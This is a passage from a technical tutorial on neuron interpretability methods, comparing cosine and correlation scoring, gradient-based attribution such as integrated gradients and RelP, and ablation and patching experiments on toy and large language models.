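Cosine passed both tests and nearly matched correlation on known concepts, but it depends on a neuron's resting value. Take a neuron with activations (2, 2, 0, 0) on four inputs. The correct concept is (1, 1, 0, 0), and a broader concept, (1, 1, 1, 0), is also present on the third input. Now add 10 to every activation, giving (12, 12, 10, 10):

| Concept | Cosine before | Cosine after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
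|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.768 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.816 | 0.889 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

The broader concept now has the higher cosine. As the constant grows, the activation vector approaches a vector with equal entries. That vector's cosine with a concept present on k of n inputs is √(k/n), so cosine ends up ranking concepts by how common they are. Correlation is the cosine of two vectors after subtracting each one's mean, so adding a constant doesn't change it.

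Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem in a network with a layer of neurons trained to detect bird features. Adding 1 to every activation reduced cosine's score on known concepts from 0.8985 to 0.0443, and none of the other measures changed. (These figures are from the table in the paper's appendix; the accompanying text gives 99.07% and 0.93%, but a second table also has 0.8985 for the original network.) Activations in this layer lie between 0 and 1, so adding 1 is a large change.

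Adding a constant to a hidden neuron's activation doesn't change what the network computes if the next layer's biases cancel it. But the constant can change the neuron's cosine similarity to a concept, so cosine can give different labels to neurons that have the same function. Cosine and correlation will be close for a neuron that is near zero on most inputs, but many neurons have other resting values.

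In the small network, for example, neuron A has activations of 16, 20, 18 and 16 on the four-token text. Its cosine similarity is 0.57 with the concept "second coordinate above zero" and 0.996 with a concept present on every token. Its correlation with "second coordinate above zero" is 0.87.

Correlation is the better default for matching neurons to concepts, but it doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output. Neurons B and C have correlations of 0.99 and 1 with "second coordinate above zero", even though they contribute very differently to the output.

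### Labels without annotators

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2023) removed the need for a labelled dataset. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to estimate how likely each picture is to contain each candidate concept. It then compares these estimates with the neuron's activations. One function for this comparison is weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), which Oikarinen and colleagues write as

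WPMI = Σ [log cᵢ − λ log μ(c)], summed over the inputs that activate the neuron

The first term favours concepts likely to be present in the neuron's top images. The second penalises concepts that are common throughout the dataset, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0, adding labels elsewhere does not lower the score, so WPMI has the same weakness as recall. If λ is 1, doubling a concept's average presence lowers the score by log 2, or about 0.69, for each activating input.

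In the extra-labels test, WPMI detected the change for at least 79% of neurons in five settings and for none in the other three. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using it because researchers would have to choose λ and the activation threshold without knowing the right answer. On known concepts, WPMI scored 0.80, below both cosine and correlation.

### Affordable scoring over the full range

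Computing a correlation properly requires concept labels for every input, so most human studies look only at the inputs that activate the neuron most. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proposes two ways to make the full evaluation affordable. In an earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), one judgement of one image costs $0.004, so having three people check a single label against all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600.

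Checking a random sample takes less effort but rarely works. An ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, so a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none from that class. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses model-guided importance sampling, which is more likely to pick images where the neuron's activation is far from its mean and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, predicts that the concept is present.

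Weighting each image by p/q prevents bias, where p is its chance in a random sample and q is its actual chance of selection. An image that is 20 times as likely to appear counts for a twentieth as much. The mixture of top and random inputs lacked this correction. In the 2025 version, guided sampling needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. If no model like SigLIP is available, choosing images by activation alone still gives a large improvement, as long as the weights are corrected.

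Raters also make mistakes, and their error rate was about 13%. If one rater judged all 50,000 images for a class with 50 correct images, that rate would produce about 6,500 false positives and 44 true ones. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability. If the prior probability that an image contains the concept is 1% and two raters both say that it does, each rating multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, and together they raise the probability to only 31%. With a prior of 50%, the same two ratings would raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's prediction for each image as the prior reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

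Evaluating a label with 90 images and two raters cost $0.72, so the 2025 study spent $720 on 1,000 labels, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two techniques. The study compared five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with each method limited to short descriptions rather than combinations of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, cut down to one concept, had the highest average correlation, 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three, including two that use large language models to write more detailed descriptions, averaged about 0.12. The researchers suggest that the language models did no better partly because they were given only strongly activating images and wrote descriptions that were too specific.

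This comparison may favour linear explanations, because the method used SigLIP to find its concepts and the evaluation used SigLIP as a prior. When the evaluation gave every image the same prior, linear explanations still came first in both networks, but led the runner-up by only about 1.2 standard errors. The CVPR version used twice as many images per neuron and three raters, and linear explanations again had the highest average.

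All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors partly explain the low scores, since the same one-concept linear explanations scored 0.24 and 0.30 in the two networks when SigLIP provided all the labels. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes a more general problem: a score based on a description depends on the quality of the description and on how interpretable the unit is. If several unrelated methods score badly on the same neuron, the neuron is the more likely cause.

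## Gradient-based attribution: estimating how much the output depends on a unit

Ablating a unit shows directly whether the output depends on it, but each unit requires a separate run of the network. A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, each with its own activation at every token. Gradient-based attribution estimates the results of all these ablations at once.

### From ablation to a gradient

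Let M(a) be the target as a function of one unit's activation. If the activation on the input is a, zero ablation changes the target from M(a) to M(0). The gradient M′(a) is the rate at which the target rises as the activation increases slightly from a. If we assume that this rate stays the same all the way down to zero, we get a first-order Taylor approximation:

M(0) ≈ M(a) + M′(a) × (0 − a)

Rearranging gives the unit's effect, M(a) − M(0) ≈ a × M′(a), which is the unit's activation times its gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues derive their neuron scores this way, with the probability of the correct answer as M. A unit with a positive score raises M, and one with a negative score lowers it.

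The method takes little compute because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks. Backpropagation starts at the target and works back through the layers, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the target with respect to every activation in the network.

In the small network, the gradient for each neuron is its output weight, so the scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 12, the same as the ablation effects calculated earlier. In a deeper network, M usually curves, so the estimate is off by the amount the curve departs from the straight line between a and zero.

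### Comparing two inputs

Attribution patching replaces zero with the unit's activation on a second input, x′:

score = (a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken at x

This estimates the effect of patching in the activation from x′. (Some papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign.) The method needs two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass (Nanda, *Attribution Patching*). Exact patching needs a forward pass for each activation, and a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024).

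The two inputs usually differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. One arithmetic pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron that only detects that the input is an addition problem should have about the same activation on both, so its score should be near zero.

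For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because the scores are approximations, they also replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values on the alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in different domains.

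### Choosing a target and a baseline

Each score depends on which target the researcher chooses and which baseline they compare the activation with. We can see how much these choices matter by giving the small network a second output, with output weights of 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 1.5 for C. On x = (3, 4), the first output is 15 and the second is 12.5.

| Target | Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
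| First output | Zero | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| First output | Activations on (4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.52 | 12 |
| First output | Activations on (0, 4) | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| First output minus second | Zero | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the baseline is the activations on (4, 0) instead of zero, B ranks above A, because A is highly active on both inputs. When the baseline is the activations on (0, 4), C drops from first to last, because its activation is 8 on both inputs and so doesn't contribute to the change in output between them. C also scores zero when the target is the difference between the outputs, since it adds 12 to each.

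The baseline also determines whether an inactive neuron can have a nonzero score. On the input (4, 0), C has an activation of 0, so its score against a zero baseline is 0. If the baseline is instead C's activation on (3, 4), which is 8, the score is (0 − 8) × 1.5 = −12. The score is negative because the output is lower than it would be if C were firing.

In language models, the target is often the difference between two logits. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a unit can have a large effect on a single logit without affecting the prediction. Taking the difference cancels this shared shift, but it also cancels the effect of units that raise both candidate words equally above the rest of the vocabulary.

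The target can be the answer's probability P or its log probability. The gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, so both targets rank units the same way on a single input. Rankings based on averages over many inputs can differ, because using P reduces the scores from inputs where the model gives the answer a low probability. Averaging can also hide units that raise the target on some inputs and lower it on others. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging.

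Even a good target depends partly on processing that the researcher may not care about. Yamamoto and colleagues wanted neurons that help answer multiple-choice questions about different cultures, but some neurons score highly on these questions only because they handle the answer format. The researchers therefore scored the neurons again on prompts that kept the answer choices and instructions but omitted the question, and subtracted these scores from the originals. They also excluded neurons that scored in the top 1% on a reading task whose answer is a country named in the passage.

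### Projecting a neuron's output onto a token

Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The model gets each token's logit by normalising the final stream and taking its dot product with a vector for that token, and we can do the same with what a single neuron adds. If the neuron has activation a and output vector u, its direct contribution to the logit of token t is

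a × (u·vₜ) / s

Here vₜ is the token's vector multiplied by the gains of the final normalisation, and s is the number that normalisation divides the stream by on this input. A neuron with a = 6, u·vₜ = 0.5 and s = 10 adds 0.3 to the logit.

This calculation needs no backward pass. For a neuron in the last MLP block, it gives the same result as activation × gradient if we treat s as a constant. For earlier neurons, it leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. At any token except the last, a neuron can influence the next word only through attention in later layers, so its direct contribution to that prediction is zero. In one test, Kramár and colleagues found that the median ratio of a unit's direct effect to its total effect was 0 over all units and 0.77 over those with any direct effect.

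*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) uses a related shortcut in GPT-2 Large. It sets a neuron to zero, passes the output of that neuron's layer straight to the final normalisation, and adds up the absolute changes in log probability for a list of words, such as hateful terms. To avoid running 2,000 example sentences for every neuron, it averages the sentences' final-layer vectors and feeds the result into the model as if it were a word. This saves a lot of computation, but the model never receives final-layer vectors as input in normal use, so the neurons may respond differently to the average than to the sentences.

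### When the gradient is zero

Activation × gradient can fail completely when an output has reached a limit, a problem called saturation. Suppose we cap the small network's output at 10. The weighted sum on x = (3, 4) is still 15, so the output is 10, and a slight change to any activation leaves it there. Every gradient is therefore 0, and so is every score, even though ablating C would reduce both the sum and the output to 3.

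Integrated gradients addresses it by averaging the gradient over a path from the baseline to the input. In the capped network, we can start with all three activations at zero and scale them up together. When they reach a fraction α of their final values, the sum is 15α. The gradients equal the output weights until the sum reaches 10, at α = 2/3, and are zero from then on. Each neuron's average gradient is therefore two-thirds of its output weight:

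| Neuron | Activation × gradient | Effect of ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The integrated gradients add up to 10, the difference between the output on this input and at the baseline. A method with this property is called complete. Ablation isn't complete. Removing A alone has no effect because B and C still keep the sum above 10, but integrated gradients attributes part of the output to A.

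The general formula for input coordinate i, with baseline x′, is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the target. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a limited number of points, each of which needs its own backward pass. Ten evenly spaced points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, give the capped network scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 7.2. They add up to 9 instead of 10 because only six of the ten points come before the cap. Comparing the total with the actual change in the output is therefore a useful check on the number of points.

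Integrated gradients originally scored a network's inputs, and Arora and colleagues describe several ways to extend it to internal units. They consider conductance the most principled. Conductance moves the input from x′ to x in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the gradient with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step, and it adds up the products:

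conductance = Σᵢ ∂F(x⁽ⁱ⁾)/∂a × (a(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − a(x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾))

A common variant averages the gradient over the path first and then multiplies it by the total change in activation. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate, but a ReLU neuron may stay at zero for part of the path. In the capped network, moving the input from (3, −4) to (3, 4) raises the output from 0.4 to 10. C is silent for the first half of this path:

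| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1.30 | 0.76 | 7.54 | 9.60 |
| Average gradient × total change | 1.30 | 0.81 | 9.77 | 11.88 |

The conductances sum to exactly 9.6, the amount by which the output rises. The variant overestimates C's contribution because its average includes gradients from the part of the path where C doesn't change.

A third version keeps the input fixed and moves the unit's activation from the baseline to its actual value. If only one unit moves, the integral equals the exact effect of replacing that unit's activation with the baseline, which in the capped network is 0 for A, 0 for B and 7 for C. But doing this separately for every unit would take more compute than ablation. An implementation that scores all units in ten backward passes has to move many of them together, so its scores are not exact ablation effects.

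### Freezing the nonlinear steps

Relevance propagation avoids the path by changing how the gradient passes through nonlinear operations. The forward pass, and therefore the output, stays the same. In the backward pass, the method treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant, which is the factor by which the operation multiplied its input in the forward pass.

In the capped network, the cap turned 15 into 10, so we treat it as multiplication by 2/3. The scores are then 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 and 12 × 2/3 = 8. These match the integrated gradients but take only one backward pass. (The two methods don't agree in every network.)

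RelP applies this idea to transformers. Arora and colleagues, who developed it at the same time as another group, freeze three operations in Llama:

| Operation | What it computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x divided by its root mean square | the divisor |
| SiLU | z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | σ(z) |
| Attention | a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens | the weights |

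With these values frozen, most of the model is linear. The exception is the gated MLP, which multiplies two sums together, so RelP needs another rule for it. For example, the neuron from the section on recording activations has a gate sum of 1 and an up sum of −8. Its activation is 0.731 × 1 × (−8) = −5.85, where 0.731 is the frozen σ(1). Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives −5.85 both times, for a total of −11.7, which counts the activation twice. The half rule divides the gradients by two, so each branch gets −2.92 and the total is correct. Without this rule, attribution would double every time a path went through a gated MLP.

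RelP is complete because its total stays the same from layer to layer. Consider a linear layer with outputs yⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, and let gⱼ be the gradient of the target with respect to yⱼ. The scores of the layer's inputs add up to

Σᵢ xᵢ (Σⱼ gⱼwⱼᵢ) = Σⱼ gⱼ (Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ) = Σⱼ gⱼyⱼ

which is the total of the scores of its outputs. The argument assumes that the layer has no bias, since a bias would take a share of the credit.

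A neuron may matter because it changes which token a later attention block attends to. RelP doesn't count this effect because it freezes the attention weights.

### Subject–verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested these methods on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of incomplete sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, such as "The parent" (which should be followed by "is") and "The parents" ("are"). Three of the four sentence types put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or add a relative clause. For each type, they computed attributions on 300 training pairs and tested the results on 40 held-out pairs. The target was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect form.

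They selected the units with the highest average attribution as the circuit and set all the others to their mean activations. Faithfulness is the share of the original logit difference that remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average logit difference, and m(nothing) is its value with every unit set to its mean. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 3.6 and the fully ablated model 0, then faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also computed this score with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. It should be near 0 if the circuit contains all the important units.

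With integrated gradients, circuits were about 100 times smaller when the researchers used MLP activations from before the down-projection instead of the MLP's output after it. The reduction was about the same in Gemma 2 2B. They attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which gives a special status to the coordinates before the down-projection but not to those of the output.

Circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but switching to RelP removed the difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both scores. Each neuron counts separately at each token, so this is less than 0.05% of the model's MLP activations on any sentence. RelP needed one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten. RelP also did better when the researchers computed attributions from single sentences alone, with zero as the baseline.

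The evidence that RelP is better is strongest for individual neurons. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for a random ranking. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and the test sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences.

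In a second, less artificial experiment, the researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and used the sum of its five highest logits as the target. RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

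One neuron in layer 23 had an effect across the whole set of 50 similar questions. Rescaling its activation switched the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that attribution can find single neurons with a consistent role, although the researchers chose this neuron for its high score and fitting description.

### How attribution patching misses important units

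Kramár and colleagues studied units that attribution patching ranks low even though patching them has a large effect. They found two causes.

The first source of error is saturation inside attention. An attention block uses a softmax to turn raw scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight on one of them is σ(z), where z is its raw score minus the other's. If z is 6, the weight is 0.998 and its gradient with respect to z is only 0.0025. If patching then lowers z by 8, to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient-based estimate of the fall is 0.02.

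To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched value and use the gradient only for the computation after it. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for the whole model. The fix applies to queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its raw scores. Estimates for MLP neurons that affect attention indirectly can still have the same problem.

The second cause is cancellation, which occurs when a unit raises the target directly but lowers it through a later layer. For example, if the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, one hundredth of the true value.

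GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. If a single layer carries the indirect effect, blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 10. In a model with 36 layers, this would raise the unit's score from 0.01 to about 0.3, which is still too low but much harder to overlook. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose rank GradDrop greatly improved. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

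AtP* combines both fixes. In a test on the language model Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention units came from recomputing the softmax.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a way to detect unreliable scores without patching. If δ is the change in activation, the largest part of the error is usually

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Their reliability score divides the size of this term by the size of the original estimate. A value well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. Adding the term to the estimate also corrects it, at about three times the cost of a backward pass.

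In the attention example, the reliability score is about 4, which is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. But the correction only raises the predicted fall from 0.02 to 0.10, and the true fall is 0.88. For such large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the predicted fall is 0.92. They report that the five-step version reduced error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

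They also find that the error comes mainly from the rest of the network. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the target (r = 0.04), and corrections based on it made the estimates worse. But their method assumes that the target changes smoothly. In the capped network, the gradient and second derivatives are zero at the input, so the one-step correction leaves C's score at 0.

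### What complete scores can't guarantee

Attribution still has limits after these numerical errors are fixed. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if each unit's score in the sum of two models is the sum of its scores in each. The theorem shows that these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves under small changes to its input.

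The capped network gives some intuition for this but doesn't prove it. Suppose a second network has no cap and instead multiplies the weighted sum by 2/3. On x = (3, 4), both networks output 10, and integrated gradients from zero gives both the same scores of 1.33, 0.67 and 8. But reducing C's activation by 10% lowers the second network's output by 0.8 and doesn't change the first network's output. Completeness determines the total change in output between the baseline and the input, which may be far apart, but not how the output changes close to the input.

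The theorem means that completeness alone is a weak reason to trust a score. But it covers what these methods can guarantee across many possible models, so they may still work on a particular trained network. The agreement circuits, for instance, passed a direct test.

*Matryoshka Attribution* argues that a method doesn't have to satisfy these conditions. It follows Bilodeau and colleagues' own recommendation to optimise directly for the task of interest, by training a ranking of units to preserve a chosen behaviour when only the top units keep their original activations. This ranking is a form of learned mask. After one training step, its scores are equivalent on average to a version of integrated gradients, but further training can move them away from it. The ranking also depends on what the researcher chose to optimise. For example, one trained to find small working circuits may not predict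 what happens when a single unit's activation changes slightly.

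## Ablation, patching and learned masks: testing what a score claims

Researchers can test a unit's attribution score by changing its activation, running the rest of the network and measuring how much the output changes. The result is exact for that one change, but it depends on the replacement value and on which other units are left intact.

### Changing one unit

Patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input, and it works in two directions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the direction that restores an answer. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is Rome. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers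 "Paris", that component was enough to change the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the model can still answer "Paris" to the Eiffel Tower prompt without that component's original activation.

Restoring a neuron's activation and removing it can give different results. Suppose we cap the small network's output at 2. On the input (0, 0), all three activations and the output are zero. Restoring neuron A's activation from x = (3, 4) raises the output to 2, the same value as on x. But removing A on x changes nothing, because B and C still supply 13, which is above the cap.

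The experiment also needs a measure of change. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits over the probability of the correct answer, which can miss units that hurt performance. (A probability that is already close to zero can't fall much further.) To detect any change in the prediction, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the new ones q:

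KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favoured. If the model was originally certain of one token, KL divergence equals −ln q for that token. A value of 0.05 then means the token keeps 95% of the probability, 0.7 means it keeps half, and 5 means it keeps less than 1%. The measure doesn't distinguish changes that improve the answer from changes that make it worse.

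### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is not inherently a neutral value for a model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both an activation's average and its deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the uncapped network, zero ablation gives effects of 2 for A, 1 for B and 12 for C. Mean ablation, using the ordinary means from the section on recording activations (18 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C), gives 0.2, 0.4 and 10.5, which moves A from second place to last.

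Removing the average can also put a network into a state that never occurs on real inputs. Suppose A never falls below 10 on ordinary inputs, and we add a later neuron D that computes ReLU(10 − a) from A's activation a and subtracts the result from the output. D's activation is zero on every ordinary input. If we set A to zero, D's activation rises to 10, and the output falls from 15 to 3. Removing C causes the same drop, although A contributes only 2. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, described earlier, are a real example, since the model fails when they are set to zero but works normally when they are set to their averages.

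Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two parts of such an effect deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value itself does, either by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting the other activations. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

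a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs

Here M(x) is the normal output, M(x, a) is the output with the activation set to a, and L measures the difference between them.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using a value from a random input, and 33.0% as much as using the mean. None of these replacements contains any information about the current input, so they attribute the extra damage to spoofing. By that reasoning, spoofing accounts for almost nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect. However, the components were attention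 heads and whole MLP blocks, and zeroing a single neuron usually disturbs the model much less.

Other studies found that the choice of replacement value mattered less. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation. The two losses were correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families whose average activations are close to zero, because both methods then insert nearly the same value. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Han and colleagues repeated their test of task-specific neurons in Qwen2.5-32B using zero ablation. Removing a domain's neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on tasks in that domain and 0.7 on others, so the neurons remained specific to their domain.

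The model really produces the values taken from a matched input, such as the same sentence with another name, which is why *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses them. The value can still conflict with the rest of the network, which is processing a different sentence. Matched pairs are also hard to construct for behaviours less regular than IOI.

Adding random noise to the input is riskier. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping names when looking for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with swapped names. In GPT-2 small, noise made an attention head that helps with IOI appear to hurt performance. The head normally detects repeated names, but largely stopped doing so when they added noise.

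Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take two matched inputs x and x′ on which a unit has activations a(x) and a(x′). Let m be the midpoint between these activations and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The dose of a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two inputs, and −1 sets it to its value on the other input. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. Ablating it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal more strongly than a full swap would. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false.

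### Testing a set of units

Even with a good replacement value, removing units one at a time can miss all the important ones. The table shows what happens when we cap the small network's output at 2 and set neurons to zero on x = (3, 4).

| Neurons removed | Sum before the cap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 |
| A | 13 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | 12 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
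| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

No single removal changes the output, but removing A and C together halves it. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore give every neuron a score of zero.

Researchers therefore test whether whole sets of neurons are necessary or sufficient. A set is necessary if removing it changes the output substantially, and sufficient if the output stays about the same when only that set remains. In the capped network, A and C are each sufficient alone, but neither is necessary.

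Shilov and colleagues ran both tests on thousands of groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They set activations to zero at the last token of a prompt and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction. A group could pass the sufficiency test simply because its layers didn't matter for the prompt, so they added a third test, removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers to check that the prediction changed. To pass, a group needed a KL divergence of at least 0.7 in the two removal tests and at most 0.2 when they kept the group and removed the rest.

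One group, found by clustering neurons with high attribution scores on the same prompts, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is normally "essential", with a probability of 0.75, but without the group the top prediction is "crucial".

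The researchers tested the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an". In the sufficiency test, they also kept four neurons from the same layers that are "always on", meaning they rank among the five most important in their layer on more than 20% of all prompts.

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
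| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |

The top token originally had an average probability of 0.57. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. On these prompts, the six neurons being tested can replace almost all of the 86,016 neurons in their layers, although they still rely on the attention blocks and on every other layer. Removing only these six did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers, possibly because some of the other neurons favour words that start with a consonant and the six normally outweigh them.

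The strong group effect doesn't mean that each member is essential. In a follow-up on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues kept only the six and the always-on neurons in these layers, then removed every possible combination of the six:

| Members removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Neuron 11888 in layer 14 and neuron 3846 in layer 5 | 0.65 |
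| Those two and neuron 14182 in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 is the strongest member. The KL divergence was 0.68 when it was the only one left, compared with 4.56 when none were left. But removing it from the full group made almost no difference, because the others could compensate. Neurons 3846 and 14182 together were enough to lower the divergence to about 0.2. The researchers call this "redundant voting", in which members contribute unequally but can partly replace each other.

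Not every group has this redundancy. A seven-neuron group in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text, such as the filename "Delta.exe". Removing just one of them, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would have found this neuron but missed all six in the "an" group.

Redundancy is also a problem for gradients. With the cap at 2, as with the cap at 10, activation × gradient is zero for all three neurons. Integrated gradients gives them 0.27, 0.13 and 1.6, which doesn't show that A could do the job alone. Shilov and colleagues' gradient scores did pick out the "an" neurons, but the ranking was within each layer, so a neuron with a small score could still rank high if the others in its layer scored even lower.

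### When later layers compensate

Redundant units can also be in later layers, where they respond to the ablation itself. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where three attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

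Scores from the intact model can miss a backup unit. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, a = 5 and b = 3, and a third unit, n = 3, has no connection to the output. Units b and n have the same activation, a gradient of zero, and no effect when we remove either one alone. But once we remove a, the output is 3, and removing b as well lowers it to 0, while removing n still does nothing. Single ablation also underestimates a, because removing it lowers the output by only 2 although it was supplying all 5.

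Gong and colleagues prove that such pairs can exist, and propose measuring each unit's ablation effect twice, before and after removing a chosen primary set S:

score of u = (effect of removing u when S is already gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

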